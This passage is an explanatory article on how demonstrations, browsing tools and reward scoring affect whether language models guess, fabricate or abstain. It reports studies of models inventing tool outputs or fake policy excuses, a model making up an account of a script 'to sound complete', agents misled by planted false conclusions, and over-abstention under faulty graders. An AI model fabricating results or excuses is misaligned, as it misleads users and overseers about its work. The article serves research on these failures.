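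Even perfect trimming would leave the model's factual errors in place. If Qwen consistently gave 1878 as the year the Tay Bridge fell, an annotator's correct "1879" would fail the recall test, and Recall Rewrite would delete it.

### Showing the model what the annotator saw

OpenAI tried recording the annotators' research in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built a simple text browser that both people and GPT-3 could use, with commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page and quote a passage. Annotators answered questions with it, and each demonstration included the commands they used. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

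An annotator asked about the engineer would search for his name, open the biographical dictionary, quote the line with his birth year and write the answer. At each step, the model in training gets the question, the visible part of the page and a summary of the steps so far. The annotator's finding, h in the formula for imitation, is therefore no longer hidden from the model. The model learns P(x | h), how an annotator answers after reading that line, and doesn't have to average over ten possible years. Asked about another engineer, it can run its own search and copy the year it finds.

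This closes the gap only for facts that annotators take from the page. If an annotator adds from memory that the engineer worked with Thomas Bouch, the model is again trained to imitate knowledge it has no access to. The same happens when an annotator avoids a website because she knows it is unreliable. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and one of its answers included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

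The quotations also let the people who compared answers check whether a quoted passage supported a claim, which takes far less time than researching the claim from scratch. In the bridge example, more raters would check the date. Nakano and colleagues warned, however, that this kind of checking rewards a model for picking sources that will convince raters, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

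Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the annotators' own 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the model's answers were true. But it almost always tried to answer, whereas GPT-3 with a cautious prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT's browser had commands to finish with an answer and to skip a question as nonsensical or controversial, but no separate command to report that a search had found nothing.

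### Searches that fail and checks that never happen

Failed lookups are still a weak point for current models with tools. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined with a made-up excuse, such as a policy that didn't exist. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned an empty, corrupted or outdated value. The prompts that tell a model how to use its tools may be part of the cause, because none of the nine software frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited specified what to do when a tool fails.

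A model may also skip a check it could easily make. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables with one value missing, told them not to guess and let them look the value up. Gemma 4 looked it up in all 512 responses, but Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without doing so in 33 of 512. Qwen3-32B could still use the evidence when it was supplied. It withdrew all 33 answers when Bronder gave it a value that undermined them, and none when he sent a reply with no information.

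In another of Bronder's experiments, 11 of 21 such answers happened to be right. A grader who looked only at the final answer would have rewarded those 11 guesses. The tasks were artificial and the two setups used different prompts, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

More capable models can do this too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from result files but invented an account of what a script did. When the user challenged it, the model checked the files and said it had made up the account "to sound complete". This is one session, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't good evidence of the cause.

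Search results can also mislead a model. *DRNOISE* (2026) planted false conclusions in the material that research agents consulted, and the agents often adopted those conclusions on tasks they had previously solved correctly.

None of these studies traces the behaviour to annotators, but they suggest that recorded demonstrations would need to include searches that find nothing, sources that disagree, and annotators who say so in their answers. A vendor that pays only for completed answers gives annotators little reason to submit such demonstrations.

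### Rewarding the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but its results depend on how answers are scored. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

The training method generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model produces one wrong birth year and one "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-way scores, "I don't know" scores 0 and the average is −0.5, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. If the other answer had been correct, it would have scored +1 and raised the average to +0.5, so training would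 have made "I don't know" less likely. Training therefore reinforces abstention mainly on questions where the model's other attempts fail.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, with no documents to consult:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
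| Imitating, with "I don't know" for questions it always got wrong | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reward, with abstentions scored as wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reward, with abstentions scored 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With the three-way reward, the model gave nearly two thirds fewer wrong answers and lost very few correct ones. When it could consult documents, its rate of correct answers also rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

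Training a model to imitate admissions of ignorance generalised poorly to other subjects. On school maths problems, the model trained this way abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right. This supports Goldberg's suggestion that models should be taught when to say "I don't know" through rewards rather than imitation.

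The table also shows why a lab might choose the worse reward. If the lab counts only correct answers, the model that never abstains scores higher, at 42.8% against 38.7%, even though most of its answers are wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue that the field usually scores models this way. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

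"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. A model given this rule can guess freely on one test and hold back on another, and labs don't have to agree on a single level of caution. Search doesn't remove the need for the rule, because a model whose search fails still gains by guessing if wrong answers carry no penalty.

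Kalai and colleagues also trace some fabrications to pretraining, which doesn't involve annotators. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a pretrained model's error rate to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its data. Better annotation can't change that, though it can affect whether the finished chatbot guesses or abstains.

### When the reward is wrong

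Too much reward for abstaining makes a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues scored "I don't know" at +0.5 instead of 0, abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7% of answers on questions that came with documents, while wrong answers fell only from 19.4% to 15.8%.

A bad grader did far more damage. They had used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the reference. When they replaced it with a simple rule, the model abstained on almost everything, and the published scores imply that it gave practically no correct answers. A rigid rule may reject correct answers that differ in wording from the reference. If a grader accepts only a share a of correct answers, a model that is right with probability p earns an average of

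2pa − 1

for answering. When a is one half, this is never above zero, so even a model that knows every answer does no better than one that always abstains.

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. Suppose a share e of the reference answers in some field are wrong, and a model loses k points for an answer marked wrong and scores zero for abstaining. A model that always gives the true answer then earns 1 − e − ke points on average. With a penalty of 1, answering beats abstaining until half the key is wrong. With a penalty of 3, it does so only until a quarter is wrong. If a lab trained on a key as faulty as the one FutureHouse audited in Humanity's Last Exam (about 29% wrong), a penalty of 3 would push a model to abstain even if it could answer correctly. Labs that use high penalties to make models cautious therefore need especially reliable answer keys.

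### What annotators still supply

The leading labs' public summaries are too brief to show how much of their fine-tuning data people wrote.

Open models give a partial view of how much the imitation stage matters. Ai2 released versions of OLMo 3 7B after each training stage, and Becker and colleagues tested them on the same 500 biographies. The model declined to write 9 after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on comparisons, and 229 after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8% in the biographies it did write, but barely changed on a broader set of topics. Most of this model's willingness to abstain therefore came after the imitation stage.

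More demonstrations don't seem to be a substitute. Qwen 3 4B did slightly worse on the biographies when trained on the far larger Tülu 3 collection than when trained on 3,468 volunteer answers, with 34.4% of its claims supported compared with 36.0%.

As labs move from imitation to rewards, annotators contribute their knowledge through reference answers and rubrics, which changes the effect of looking things up. If an annotator looks up the engineer's birth year, 1843, and writes it in a demonstration, she trains the model to state a year it hasn't learned. If she puts it in an answer key instead, the model earns the point only when it produces the year itself. If the reward also penalizes wrong years but not abstaining, her research helps train the model to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer.

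A rubric can undo this if its writer thinks only about what a good answer contains. Suppose a specialist awards two points for naming the designer of the Tay Bridge and deducts nothing for a wrong name. A model with a 10% chance of getting the name right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If the rubric deducted two points for a wrong name, the same guess would lose 1.6 points on average. The specialist knows that Thomas Bouch designed the bridge, and so may never consider what the model should write when it could only guess.
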